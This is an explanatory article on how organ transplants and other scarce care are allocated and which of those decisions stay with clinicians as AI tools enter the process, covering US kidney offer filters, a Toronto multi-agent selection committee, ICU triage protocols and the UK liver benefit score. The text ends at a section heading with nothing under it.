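# Which Decisions Stay with Clinicians When AI Assists Organ Transplant and Other Clinical Allocation

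## How are organs and other scarce care allocated, and what does software do?

Organ allocation is the process of deciding which patient receives a donated organ when there are too few for everyone who needs one. In the United States, about 100,000 people are waiting at any given time, the vast majority for a kidney, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). Computers have long ranked the candidates. Newer software learns to predict outcomes from patient records, or reads and writes clinical text. In response, designers, professional bodies and lawmakers have insisted that certain decisions stay with people.

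Judging that demand requires knowing who or what makes the decisions now, which varies from step to step. A kidney from a deceased American donor goes through most of the important steps, which involve three kinds of choice. Someone sets the rules, such as how much weight to give waiting time relative to expected survival. Someone or something applies those rules to the people currently on the list. And someone judges individual cases, such as whether the kidney suits a particular 61-year-old.

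### Setting the rules

In 1984, Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act, which barred the sale of organs and directed the government to create a matching system. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include transplant hospitals, organ procurement organisations and tissue-typing laboratories, writes the detailed rules. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees the network. New rules start as proposals, which go out for public comment and revision before the board of directors votes on them, according to HRSA's *Transplant System Infographic*.

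The last big rewrite of the kidney rules illustrates what the votes are about. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) recounts it from the research of David Robinson, who studies automated decision-making. Work began in 2003. A 2008 proposal would have maximised the years of life gained from transplants, which meant systematically moving younger patients ahead of older ones. A later draft matched most kidneys to recipients within 15 years of the donor's age, and the government objected that this breached the Age Discrimination Act. One patient with polycystic kidney disease complained that favouring the young would punish people whose healthy habits had kept their own kidneys working longer, so that they reached the list later. The board approved a version, described by OPTN (2013), that gives the 20% of adults with the longest estimated survival after transplant priority for the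 best 20% of kidneys. Better data would have made the forecasts behind each draft more accurate, but the board would still have had to choose between the drafts.

Software can help compare allocation rules. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, a 2025 paper, describes a simulator that combines learned models of offer acceptance and of survival before and after transplant, so that researchers can test alternative rules. One candidate policy considerably outperformed the current heart rules in simulation, but a person still has to choose the measure used to compare them. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist whose matching algorithm has run in kidney exchanges since 2010, described the same division of labour in a talk summarised by Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, with people choosing the ethical goals and AI pursuing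 them optimally. There is disagreement over which people should choose those goals. In a February 2026 letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), patient groups complained that the final direction of lung policy appeared to override the unanimous advice of the network's own expert committee.

### From referral to the waiting list

A patient enters the system when a doctor refers them to a transplant hospital. The hospital runs blood tests, chest imaging and cancer screening, often over several months, and then decides whether to put the patient on the waitlist. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026) reports on 720,348 adults whom doctors referred for a kidney between 2014 and 2025. Only 19% completed the evaluation, and 48% never started it. Older, poorer, unmarried and Spanish-speaking patients were less likely to progress,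 as were patients at smaller centres. The researchers suspect that smaller programmes are more selective, but they also attribute much of the variation to the difficulty of the process, so much of this selection may happen without anyone deciding it.

When a hospital refuses a patient, it is making a judgement about that individual, and hospitals judge differently. A kidney specialist told ABC News that a patient refused by one hospital may get a transplant at another.

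Listing also determines which organs a candidate can be offered. Kidneys have a quality score, the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), calculated from facts about the donor. A kidney with a KDPI of 85% has a higher expected risk of failure than 85% of the kidneys in a reference group, so lower scores are better. OPTN policy requires a programme to get a candidate's written consent before the candidate can receive offers of kidneys above 85%.

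### The match run and the offer

When a donor becomes available, the procurement organisation (the regional body that recovers organs) enters the donor's details into the network's computer system. The software removes every candidate whose blood type or body size rules the organ out, then ranks the rest. It produces a new list, called a match run, for each organ, according to *Is it really a list?* by UNOS, the non-profit that operates the matching technology. *Organ allocation* (2025), by the procurement organisation LifeSource, reports that one list can hold thousands of names.

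The ranking for kidneys is based on waiting time, immune compatibility, distance, expected survival benefit, whether the candidate is a child and whether the candidate once donated an organ, according to HRSA's *How Organ Allocation Works*. For livers, medical urgency and distance matter most. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score measures urgency for patients aged 12 and over, using blood tests to estimate how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant. Some schemes instead use a benefit score, which compares predicted survival with and without the organ, as the UK's Transplant Benefit Score does for livers. Whichever score is used, rules alone determine who comes first once the data are in, without anyone exercising judgement.

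Clinicians use their judgement again once a kidney is offered. The procurement organisation must offer it to candidates in the order of the match run, and each hospital has one hour to review the donor's data and enter either a refusal or a "provisional yes". *Reducing Kidney Discard With Artificial Intelligence Decision Support* (Threlkeld, Ashiku and colleagues, 2021) reports, from interviews with people across the system, that centres often enter a provisional yes just to keep their options open. Much of the work of placing lower-quality kidneys happens after midnight. New information arrives once surgeons have recovered the organ, and the transplanting surgeon can still decline up to the moment of transplantation, when a refusal is most likely to lead to the kidney being discarded. Under network policy, the surgeon or physician responsible for the candidate makes "the final decision whether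 to transplant the organ".

Surgeons use this freedom very differently. One large study found that how quickly a patient gets a kidney varies roughly 16-fold between centres, partly because some surgeons have more experience with organs from older and sicker donors. Incentives may also contribute. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, point out that a public registry rates programmes partly on whether transplanted organs survive one year, so a failed operation can hurt a hospital more than a successful one helps it. By their account, some refusals protect the programme's record more than the patient, though the size of the effect is hard to determine.

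### Exceptions

Every stage allows exceptions to the rules. A liver programme that thinks MELD understates a patient's danger can ask a national review board for a higher score. If the board does not decide within 21 days, the patient gets the requested score. A hospital may also, if it documents the reason, transplant an organ into someone who was not on the match run, for example because the donor's family named a recipient.

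The exception that has caused the most trouble is out-of-sequence allocation, in which staff place an organ with someone other than the next candidate on the match run. They usually do this to save time, because surgeons normally transplant a kidney within 36 hours of recovery and a heart within six, and working down a long list of refusals uses up those hours. Staff record a code for each candidate they skip, such as "donor medical urgency".

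Who may make this choice is itself in dispute. Anagnostides and colleagues describe official policy as authorising procurement organisations to bypass the queue when an organ is at risk. The federal health department reads the regulation differently. In the advice quoted in OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, the power to depart from the list to avoid waste belongs to transplant centres, and procurement organisations do not have it. The practice was anything but marginal, with 4,595 kidneys placed this way in 2024 by the count in Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*

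### Six levels of assistance

Software varies widely in how directly it affects the outcome. Threlkeld and colleagues describe a range from no assistance through suggestions to supervised and then unsupervised operation. A finer scale makes it easier to see what the clinician still does.

At the lowest level, a system shows data, such as the donor's medical history and KDPI that offer software displays to the surgeon. At the next level, it makes predictions. Among other tools, *2024 transplant AI symposium* (Koivu, Azarfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the Probability of Delay or Discard model, which estimates how likely a kidney is to be delayed or discarded. Its C-statistic is about 0.87, meaning that, given one kidney that was delayed or discarded and one that was not, it assigns the first a higher risk about 87% of the time. A system can also rank people or options, as the match run does.

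Some systems go further and recommend what the clinician should do. Ramesh and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic tool that proposes doses of tacrolimus, a drug against organ rejection; 15 clinicians tried it in a simulated setting, where it was 70–80% accurate. A more ambitious project in Toronto, presented at the same symposium, uses AI agents to play the members of a transplant selection committee (a liver specialist, a cardiologist, a social worker and so on) and reach a consensus on whether a patient should be a candidate. On more than 8,000 past cases, it was 92% accurate at identifying the patients who would benefit at one year. Several centres are now running it in silent trials, where it processes real cases without influencing care. Forecasting one-year benefit is only part of a committee's work, because the decision about whom to list also depends on what the programme thinks it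 owes, and to whom.

A system decides when its output determines the result unless someone intervenes. The match software already does this whenever it excludes a candidate with an incompatible blood type, and nobody objects. A system acts when it also carries out the result, as the network's kidney offer filters do.

### How a filter or a ranking settles the outcome

An offer filter stops offers of certain kidneys from reaching a given hospital. The case for it is strong. According to Koivu and colleagues, more than 60% of centres never transplanted kidneys that the discard model rated as high-risk, yet 35% of the offers of such kidneys went to centres that never accepted them, while the organs sat on ice. *Getting to Yes Faster*, a conference abstract, describes how the filters' developers used decision trees to model each centre's past behaviour. In the pilot, participating centres avoided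 67% of kidney offers, according to a second abstract (*Centers Avoided 67% of Kidney Offers*, 2021).

Under OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Offer Filters* (2023), the system looks at a programme's last 365 days and creates an offer filter for a type of kidney if the programme refused every offer from at least 20 donors of such kidneys and transplanted none, while other hospitals transplanted those it refused. It switches the filters on by default for programmes that treat adults and generates a new set every six months. Some patients are exempt, including children, the medically urgent and people whose antibodies rule out more than 90% of donors. Programmes can remove a filter or exclude individual candidates from it. The default took effect on 14 November 2024, according to HRSA's *Policies*.

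If the filter applies to a kidney for a high-ranking patient at such a hospital, and the patient falls under none of the exemptions, the surgeon never sees the offer. The kidney goes to a patient elsewhere without the surgeon having refused it. Judging by the past year's record, the surgeon would probably have refused it anyway. But those earlier refusals concerned other patients, and a programme that no longer receives a type of kidney has little occasion to reconsider it. The hospital controls the filter because it can opt out, though it may lose that option. OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Kidney Offer Filters*, a set of slides by the network's committee, calls the default a first phase in a potential move to mandatory filters that programmes could not alter.

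Rankings work the same way, though less visibly. If the surgeon for the 28th candidate accepts the kidney, the 29th gets no offer, and no clinician has compared the two patients. People set the ranking's weights years earlier, without considering either patient. In this system, clinicians make the final decision only on the offers that reach them.

### Formulas, predictive models and language models

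The software behind these steps comes in three types, which differ in what people can check and what they can limit.

A fixed formula applies published weights to a short list of variables. In its original form, MELD was 3.78 times the natural logarithm of bilirubin, plus 11.2 times that of the clotting measure INR, plus 9.57 times that of creatinine, plus a constant of 6.43. Anyone with the lab results and a calculator can reproduce a patient's score. Statisticians usually derive the weights from data, and the formula is fixed only in the sense that the weights stay the same until someone publicly changes them. The network changed KDPI's weights in October 2024, when it refitted the index without the donor's race or hepatitis C status.

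Training on past cases determines how a learned predictive model combines its inputs, and the model may have far too many internal weights for anyone to read. DynaMELD, a deep-learning alternative to MELD, was trained on data from over 53,000 American patients and takes account of how a patient's values change over time. Its concordance (the same kind of measure as the C-statistic) was 0.5% higher than that of the current version of MELD. That is a small improvement for giving up a score that a patient's doctor can work out by hand, although larger gains may come. The output is still a number whose meaning the designers define in advance.

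A language model takes in text and produces text, and its basic design doesn't limit it to one type of output. Clinical Camel, an early medical model that its developers adapted from Meta's Llama 2, can answer an exam question or comment on a patient's record. A language model asked to summarise a candidate's file may add that the candidate looks like a poor risk, and a reader may take that as advice. A formula for liver urgency can't add an opinion about who deserves the liver, because it produces only a score.

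### Intensive-care beds and insurance coverage

Intensive-care triage raises the same issues under different conditions. It determines who gets a bed or a ventilator when a hospital has too few, as many feared would happen during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals and governments write the protocols, which often rely on a score for organ failure, and a triage officer or team applies them. There is no national list, and triage can also involve taking a ventilator away from a patient who is already on it.

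Insurers decide whether a plan will pay for a treatment, usually by judging whether it is a "medical necessity". Companies define the term in documents such as Optum's *Transplant Review Guidelines* (2026), which has a section for each organ. When an insurer refuses coverage, it saves money, and the treatment does not go to another patient. The coverage decision can also come before every other step in kidney allocation, because a patient who cannot pay for a transplant may never get onto the waiting list.

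## Which decisions are kept for people, and on what grounds?

A reserved decision is one that a named person or body must make and that a system must not. Published rules and position papers reserve five, though rarely all in one place:

- the weights that a scheme gives to competing values, such as rescuing the sickest patient or getting the most years from an organ
- who is eligible for the waiting list
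- when to make an exception
- whether to accept a particular organ for a particular patient
- when to refuse a patient, or to withdraw something the patient already has, such as a place on the list or a ventilator

In the United States, the five decisions are divided among the OPTN board, hospital committees, review boards and surgeons. Bedside clinicians don't set the weights, for instance, so a promise that "the final decision" stays with clinicians is incomplete unless it specifies which decision.

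### How specific the documents are

The broadest statement comes from the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), whose central position on adoption is that AI should "augment, not replace, human expertise". Its working group, which included surgeons, data scientists, bioethicists and transplant recipients, made five recommendations. Clinicians should supply good data, know the ethical guidelines, check that tools have regulatory approval and understand what each tool is for. Professionals, patients and the public should take part in development.

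None of the five names a decision that a system must not make. The paper does more to protect clinicians' ability to decide. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts, and suggests periodic "AI-off" practice so that clinicians keep their skills. The group acknowledges that its paper is broad, calls it a starting point, and wants patients and the public to help decide where AI should not be used.

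In *Beyond generalist AI*, Jbara, Kanal and colleagues (2026) propose transplant-specific foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. They insist that "final adjudication" over allocation, matching and treatment stays with the clinical team. In the near term, such a model may prepare committee meetings, summarise organ offers and sort patients for follow-up after transplant. Clinicians would see the model's uncertainty, could override its recommendations, and would have an audit trail.

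The sentence leaves all three areas to clinical teams, but no clinical team adjudicates allocation in the American system, where the match run applies weights that a board has chosen. The sentence presumably means only that a model should not determine who gets an organ, but read literally, it would give clinicians a power they don't now have. Haller, Brazhnik and Fenton (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making for End-Stage Organ Failure*, stay closer to existing practice. They want clinicians to keep authority over patient care, specifically including the decision about whether a patient is suitable for a transplant.

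Crisis triage protocols specify more exactly who decides. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* compares New York State's 2007 and 2015 guidelines. Under both, a triage officer or committee, not the patient's attending physician, decides whether a patient gets a ventilator. Each hospital chooses which to use, because some rural hospitals lack the staff for a committee. The 2015 version also defines "survival" as surviving the acute illness, which keeps personal views about a patient's long-term prospects or quality of life out of the decision.

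Several other protocols, covered by the review *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, call for the officer to be an experienced critical-care physician who has no direct contact with the patient. Others recommend a team, partly so that no individual carries the burden alone, and this team includes someone from outside the intensive-care unit. A hospital guide, *Fair allocation of scarce medical resources during COVID-19 pandemic*, gives the decision to at least two members of the hospital's administration, such as the intensive-care director, who must inform the patient and document the process in the medical record.

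Requiring a human to decide leaves open which human, and Thailand and New York differ on this. Thailand's Medical Profession Act of 1982 allows only the attending physician to decide on prognosis and treatment. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* therefore proposes a committee of three that applies the criteria, reassesses each patient every 48 hours and advises the physician. New York excludes the attending physician from the decision, presumably because attending physicians owe loyalty to their own patient and would have to weigh that patient against strangers.

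### Two tools that share a label

Developers call many different things "decision support", as two transplant tools show. The first, TOPHAT, estimates the probability that transplant centres will accept a given donor heart. Most potential donor hearts in the United States go unused, and TOPHAT comes from a study of what predicts acceptance, *Prediction of donor heart acceptance for transplant and its clinical implications* (Wayda, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The study covered 73,948 potential donors from 2005 to 2020, along with a more closely documented group from the later years.

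TOPHAT predicts how likely surgeons are to accept a donor heart. It doesn't estimate how well the heart would work in any patient or name a recipient, and it cannot output "decline". Its prediction could still influence the decision, because staff who see a low probability may give up on a heart sooner and so help cause the predicted refusal.

Hasjim, Azarfar and colleagues published the full study of the Toronto selection committee system in *The Lancet Digital Health* in April 2026. *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care* (Kolbinger and Kather, 2026) describes its design. Four language-model agents, each in the role of a committee member, read a standard summary of the patient that an AI has prepared from national registry data. They jointly recommend a transplant if it would probably improve the patient's survival at six months or one year, and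 decline if the patient has a contraindication (a condition that rules out a transplant) or would not benefit.

Besides its 92% accuracy on benefit at one year, the system was 94.9% accurate on benefit at six months and 98.2% on absolute contraindications. The choice of cases inflates these figures. According to *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, from UHN, the Toronto hospital network that developed the system, the researchers examined the outcomes of transplant recipients and then created simulated patients, some with conditions that rule out a transplant. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* also describes the real patients as recipients, so human committees had already approved all of them. Most liver recipients survive their first year, so a system that approved everyone would also score well on that group. Nobody can know how the patients whom committees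 rejected would have fared with a new liver.

The system's errors included declining some patients whom real committees had accepted and approving some who died within six months or a year. UHN attributes the errors largely to cancer-related factors and complicated medical histories. Committees would presumably most like help with such cases.

The system also recommended transplants slightly less often for women, Hispanic and multiracial patients, people with bile-duct disease and, unexpectedly, residents of better-off areas and people with only a grade-school education. Its developers judged its decisions fair overall. *When AI Decides Who Gets an Organ*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, is more critical. Based on a simulated liver committee, it argues that accurate agents can still systematically disadvantage patients by sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status,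 because the agents rely on insurance type, education and neighbourhood deprivation. Both views may be right, since even a small gap can consistently disadvantage the same groups.

Divya Sharma, a senior author of the Toronto study, calls such systems decision-support tools and told York University that final responsibility must always remain with transplant teams. Yet the Toronto system's output is to accept or decline a candidate, which is the decision the committee meets to make. A practical test of whether a tool only supports a decision is whether a clerk could copy its output straight into the "decision" field of the patient's record. The Toronto system's output could be copied this way, leaving the committee only to agree or disagree. TOPHAT's could not, because the surgeon still has to make a decision after reading "31% likely to be accepted".

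### A non-decision scope for a kidney-offer tool

A non-decision scope is a document, or part of one, that lists what a system must not decide. Hospitals already write down their staff's roles. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* describes how planners in San Diego County wrote job action sheets for triage teams and specified the training and experience a triage officer needs.

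The scope below is invented. It covers a tool for an American hospital, similar to one in a research project described on the University of Oxford's *Transplant* page. The project's models, trained on 20 years of UK registry data, address whether a patient should accept the kidney on offer or wait for a better one. They predict several outcomes at once, including death, removal from the waiting list, and transplantation with survival of both the patient and the organ. Each prediction comes with the factors behind it and a measure of uncertainty.

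| | Accept or decline this kidney | Stop receiving a type of kidney | Take the patient off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the decision | The surgeon or physician responsible for the candidate, after talking to the patient | The director of the transplant programme | The selection committee |
| Permitted outputs | Separate estimates of each outcome, for accepting and for waiting, with their ranges | The programme's past refusals by type of donor, and what became of those kidneys elsewhere | Dates and test results from the record; a notice that a review is due |
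| Forbidden outputs | "Accept" or "decline"; a single combined score; a colour that implies either answer; comparisons with other candidates | Hiding an offer or moving it down the screen | "Unsuitable"; a forecast of whether the patient will take medication; remarks about character |
| Trigger for handover | Missing biopsy or other key donor data; a patient unlike those in the training data | New surgeons, or a change in the patient's condition since the last review | Any request to judge suitability |
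| Record kept | The estimates, software version and time; the decision and the surgeon's reason | Who set the filter, why, and when it expires | Who attended, their reasons, and the notice to the patient |

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the hospital is offered a kidney with a KDPI of 88% for a 61-year-old woman who has consented to kidneys above 85%. The tool estimates her risk of dying within a year at 6% if she accepts and 9% if she waits, but it also predicts that this kidney is more likely to fail within five years than a later one. Which risk matters more depends on how she feels about another two years of dialysis. A combined score would have to assign a value to those two years, so the ban on combined scores leaves that judgement to her and her surgeon.

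If the biopsy result is missing, the tool passes the case to a person. Deferral usually means doing this without recommending an outcome. Because this tool never recommends one, it must also withhold its estimates and report that the biopsy result is missing.

The scope's obvious weakness is that a surgeon who sees 6% next to 9% at two in the morning may well take the comparison as advice, and banning certain words does not prevent that. Showing the risk of organ failure just as prominently helps a little.

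### Why keep these decisions for people?

People disagree about who should get a kidney, even when they have better data. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each chose between two imaginary patients at a time, who could differ in expected years of life gained, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious crimes. Everyone saw the same two difficult pairs, and 14 people chose patient A in one pair and 12 in the other.

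The interviewees also reasoned in different ways. Some counted a patient's dependants, while one considered only whether the patient had any, reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Ten used thresholds or similar adjustments that a simple weighted sum would not capture. Four changed their minds as they talked, including one who had ruled out considering working hours and then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements or said more information might change them.

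The study was small and used laypeople and hypothetical patients, but it suggests that a model fitted to such choices would misrepresent the people who made them, some of whom had no settled view until they had talked the matter through. It gives much less reason to leave the choice to a surgeon, who would only add one more view of how much each factor should count. If anything, moral disagreement is a reason to give the choice to a body that debates in public and then votes. Kidney specialists may agree, since in earlier research that Keswani and colleagues cite, they preferred to leave the social considerations to policymakers.

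A model can also include weights that nobody voted on. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) imagine two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because of an unfavourable immune system and the other because they are likely to stop taking their medication. In a survey of 172 UK adults, split into groups at random, 91.9% accepted using a non-behavioural prediction, but only 69.8% accepted giving a patient lower priority because they were predicted not to take their medication.

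The paper finds no ethically relevant difference between the two kinds of prediction and defends using both. It also points out that the UK's Transplant Benefit Score may already take behaviour into account indirectly, because one of its variables, hepatitis C status, is associated with injecting drugs. Whoever chose that variable may have taken a side on a contested question without noticing. Reserving the decision about weights for the responsible body means little unless that body also approves the inputs.

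A second ground is that the data are incomplete. Jbara and colleagues explain that a recipient's information is held in one hospital's records, while information about the donor is scattered across other hospitals, laboratories and procurement organisations. A model given only the recipient's data may overestimate suitability and favour patients whose charts look strong. The data often omit the patient's own aims too. Haller and colleagues cite research in which patients put day-to-day coping above a medical cure, a priority that may conflict with what their doctors want.

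The argument that clinicians should decide because they know things the model doesn't is only as strong as that difference in knowledge. Hospitals can reduce the difference by linking records and using software to ask patients what they want. The argument is strongest for a surgeon who has just examined the organ. It is fairly weak for people who only read the file, such as a committee working from a two-page summary, who may know no more than the model does.

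Accountability is another reason to keep decisions with people. When a patient dies after a refusal, the family needs someone who can answer for it, and software can't lose a licence or face a hearing. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* summarises research suggesting that British transplant recipients are generally open to AI but wary of its unsupervised use for high-stakes tasks, and want clinicians to remain clearly responsible. The law also adds duties. But naming a responsible clinician is not enough, because a surgeon cannot sensibly answer for an offer that a filter removed before anyone saw it.

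Patients may also claim a right to reasons. If a committee refuses a patient, they need to know why so they can contest the decision, change what can be changed or try another hospital. Kolbinger and Kather think systems like Toronto's could explain decisions well because they write out a chain of reasoning that a committee can check against the record. The European society's working group is more cautious, citing emerging evidence that when an AI is wrong, its explanations can make clinicians more confident and their decisions worse.

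Human committees don't have a strong record of explaining their decisions either. OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint Calls for Greater Transparency in Organ Transplant Selection Committees* describes doctors' calls for a more open process, and in 2022 the US National Academies recommended major changes to make selection more transparent and improve communication with patients. A right to reasons applies whether people or software make the decision, so it does not by itself favour people.

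### The case for leaving more to software

Human judgement varies a great deal, as the 16-fold gap between American kidney centres suggests, and some patients lose their chance of a transplant as a result. The Toronto team built its system because selection committees, despite guidelines and good intentions, reach different conclusions within and between hospitals. A written protocol does not remove the problem. *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* concluded that triage officers given a pandemic protocol need careful selection and training to improve their agreement.

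Some of the variation is associated with patients' race. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital analysed data on more than 160,000 transplant candidates from 2010 to 2020. The odds that physicians would accept a liver offer were 7% lower for Black patients than for white patients. For lungs, the odds were 20% lower among patients with similar characteristics. The researchers did not conclude that clinician bias was the main cause, and some refusals may have had good clinical reasons. Still, the disparity arises in a decision that every document reserves for clinicians, and reserving it more firmly would not reduce the disparity.

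Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) make a philosophical case for AI allocation in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* They argue that liver allocation is already largely algorithmic and that MELD predicts urgency more accurately than clinicians do. If a guideline gives 70% of the weight to urgency and 30% to predicted survival, a program will apply those weights every time, whereas a committee may favour the patient who looks likely to do well.

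The paper distinguishes between writing the weights into such a program explicitly and training a model on past human decisions. Training avoids the awkward job of stating the weights, but it also preserves old biases, although pooling the verdicts of many committees might dilute the prejudices of any one. The argument for explicit weights is stronger, and it is compatible with much of what the documents reserve for people. People would still choose the values, but they would lose the power to apply them differently from case to case, which is harder to defend than the power to choose them. The paper adds the condition that the software must in fact be more accurate and consistent than people, and it stops short of concluding that AI should allocate livers.

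Each handover to a person also uses up some of the few hours for which an organ stays usable. Reserving a decision for a person also places a burden on them. One of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math", so that the human who followed it need not feel guilty. That wish is understandable, particularly for a triage officer who must take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. But it is hard to reconcile with accountability, since a person who feels no responsibility for a choice may not examine it carefully.

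Public opinion is less hostile to AI in allocation than the professional statements might suggest. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 UK laypeople, of whom 69.2% found AI in liver allocation acceptable, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally. Most expected it to be less biased (82.0%) and more consistent (89%) than humans. When participants divided 100 points among the qualities they wanted in a decision-maker, accuracy received the most, the ability to explain a decision the second fewest, and empathy the fewest. This is some evidence against basing the case for human decisions entirely on people's ability to give reasons and show compassion.

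About 73% of the same participants thought AI was less likely to take account of the nuances of individual cases, and 61.6% agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare. One in ten said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used, and a fall in donations of that size could lead to more deaths than better allocation would prevent. The survey did not offer a human alternative when it asked whether AI was acceptable. The researchers left it out to avoid skewing answers against AI, but this may have made the answers too favourable. The participants answered before ChatGPT made language models familiar.

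Most respondents (87.2%) wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI. In the American interviews, 17 of the 20 participants also wanted caution and substantial human oversight, and 13 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation. Many people seem willing to let software propose who gets an organ as long as someone can overrule it. But a committee that can overrule the software for any reason could bring back the inconsistency the software was meant to remove.

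## What happened when allocation schemes gave clinicians little or much discretion?

In March 2018, the United Kingdom began relying heavily on a formula to choose who receives a donated liver, and hospitals could not overrule it. In the United States, meanwhile, procurement staff were passing over more and more of the patients at the top of the match run. These changes show fairly well what can go wrong when clinicians have little discretion over a ranking and when the people placing organs have a lot, although nobody designed either change as an experiment.

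### How the UK's benefit score works

Before 2018, a liver from a donor who had died after a brain injury usually went first to the transplant centre for that area, whose doctors picked the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation in the UK, wanted a national system. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, NHS Blood and Transplant considered giving livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those whose lives a transplant would extend the most. These goals favour different people, and in 2014 a working group recommended the third.

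The result was the Transplant Benefit Score. For each available liver, it predicts how much of the next five years each compatible patient would live with that liver and how much without a transplant, then subtracts the second figure from the first. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer. The original version used 28 variables, 21 describing the recipient and seven the donor, according to Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues. The current one uses 22, including the patient's age, blood results and tumour size, and the donor's age and cause of death.

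The score is a regression formula that statisticians built by fitting survival models to the records of past patients. It does not learn from the cases it ranks. The statisticians re-estimated its weights in October 2022, and in May 2023 they set the weight for whether the patient is in hospital to zero. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the score AI only in the sense that it comes from data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work out in their heads.

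The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. Suppose a woman of 30 and a man of 64 could both use the same liver.

| | Woman, 30 | Man, 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived with the liver, counting only the next five | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Years lived without a transplant, counting only the next five | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| **Capped benefit** | **2.0** | **3.6** |
| Years lived with the liver, no cap | 35 | 13 |
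| Years lived without a transplant, no cap | 3 | 0.8 |
| **Uncapped benefit** | **32** | **12.2** |

With the cap, the man gets the offer, although the woman would gain almost 20 more years of life than he would. Her body copes better with the disease, so her predicted survival on the waiting list is longer, which lowers her score. Nearly all the life she would gain comes after the five years end, so it doesn't count.

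Modelling based on 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit found a similar pattern. Patients aged 60 or over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49 on UKELD, the standard British measure of the severity of liver disease. Yet the score predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, the predictions were almost identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older patients' median score was therefore nearly twice as high. Some older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while they were still too well to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to become dangerously ill to reach it.

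The score was supposed to account for both urgency and survival after the operation, but Narayanan and colleagues point out that the cap also makes it measure mostly urgency. About 85% of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is roughly 4.5 years for almost everyone and barely affects the ranking.

A patient group had warned about the five-year cap in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The designers chose five years because they lacked good data for longer periods. That was a reasonable statistical choice, but it also determined how much a young person's later life should count, and it isn't clear that anyone with the authority to decide that realised it was being decided.

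Favouring older patients who are likely to die sooner, as the score does, makes sense if the aim is to prevent deaths among people who are waiting. After the scheme began, death rates on the waiting list evened out across age groups, and fewer patients died in the short term. But the scheme's stated aim was to maximise the life gained from each transplant, and the cap is hard to defend by that measure.

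### What the surgeon can and cannot decide

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), known as POL196, sets the rules for offering livers. When the score selects a patient, the transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. The surgeon is responsible for deciding whether to accept, considering both the donor and the recipient. The centre can accept the liver only for the patient named in the offer. If the surgeon declines, the liver goes to the next patient in the national ranking, who may be at another hospital.

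Without this restriction, a centre could accept a liver for its highest-ranked patient and then give it to someone else. The national ranking would then determine only which hospital got the liver, and local doctors would choose the patient, as they did before 2018.

Surgeons often decline the livers they are offered. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 9,915 offers to named patients between March 2018 and September 2025, excluding a few months of the pandemic. Only about 2,600 livers went to adults whom the scheme had named on its main lists. One patient received 34 offers. Many of the refusals were presumably sensible, since some livers turn out to be unusable, but a patient's position on the list doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

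The score isn't used for every liver, either. Centres choose the recipient for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped (donation after circulatory death), for some livers from children, and for the small left segment of a liver split between two patients. They also choose the recipient when a liver goes to "fast track", which happens after seven named patients have declined it for reasons to do with the donor or the organ, or when a centre turns it down late in the process. Over the same seven and a half years, surgeons transplanted 1,699 livers donated after circulatory death, and another 777 livers went to recipients through fast track. The benefit score determined the recipient of roughly 2,400 livers, well under half of the total.

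Patients likely to die within days have a separate list, ordered by blood group and time of registration. A surgeon who wants to use a liver for a patient lower on that list must first discuss it with surgeons at the centres whose patients rank higher. The surgeon therefore has to justify the exception to colleagues whose patients would lose out.

NHS Blood and Transplant can also suspend the restriction on named offers. It did so from 27 March to 9 July 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, when centres could use such an offer for any clinically urgent patient. Surgeons performed 140 planned adult liver transplants in those months. The circumstances were too unusual to show whether letting centres choose worked better than using the score, but the episode shows that the restriction was a matter of policy and that officials could lift it quickly.

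### The patient who had no appeal

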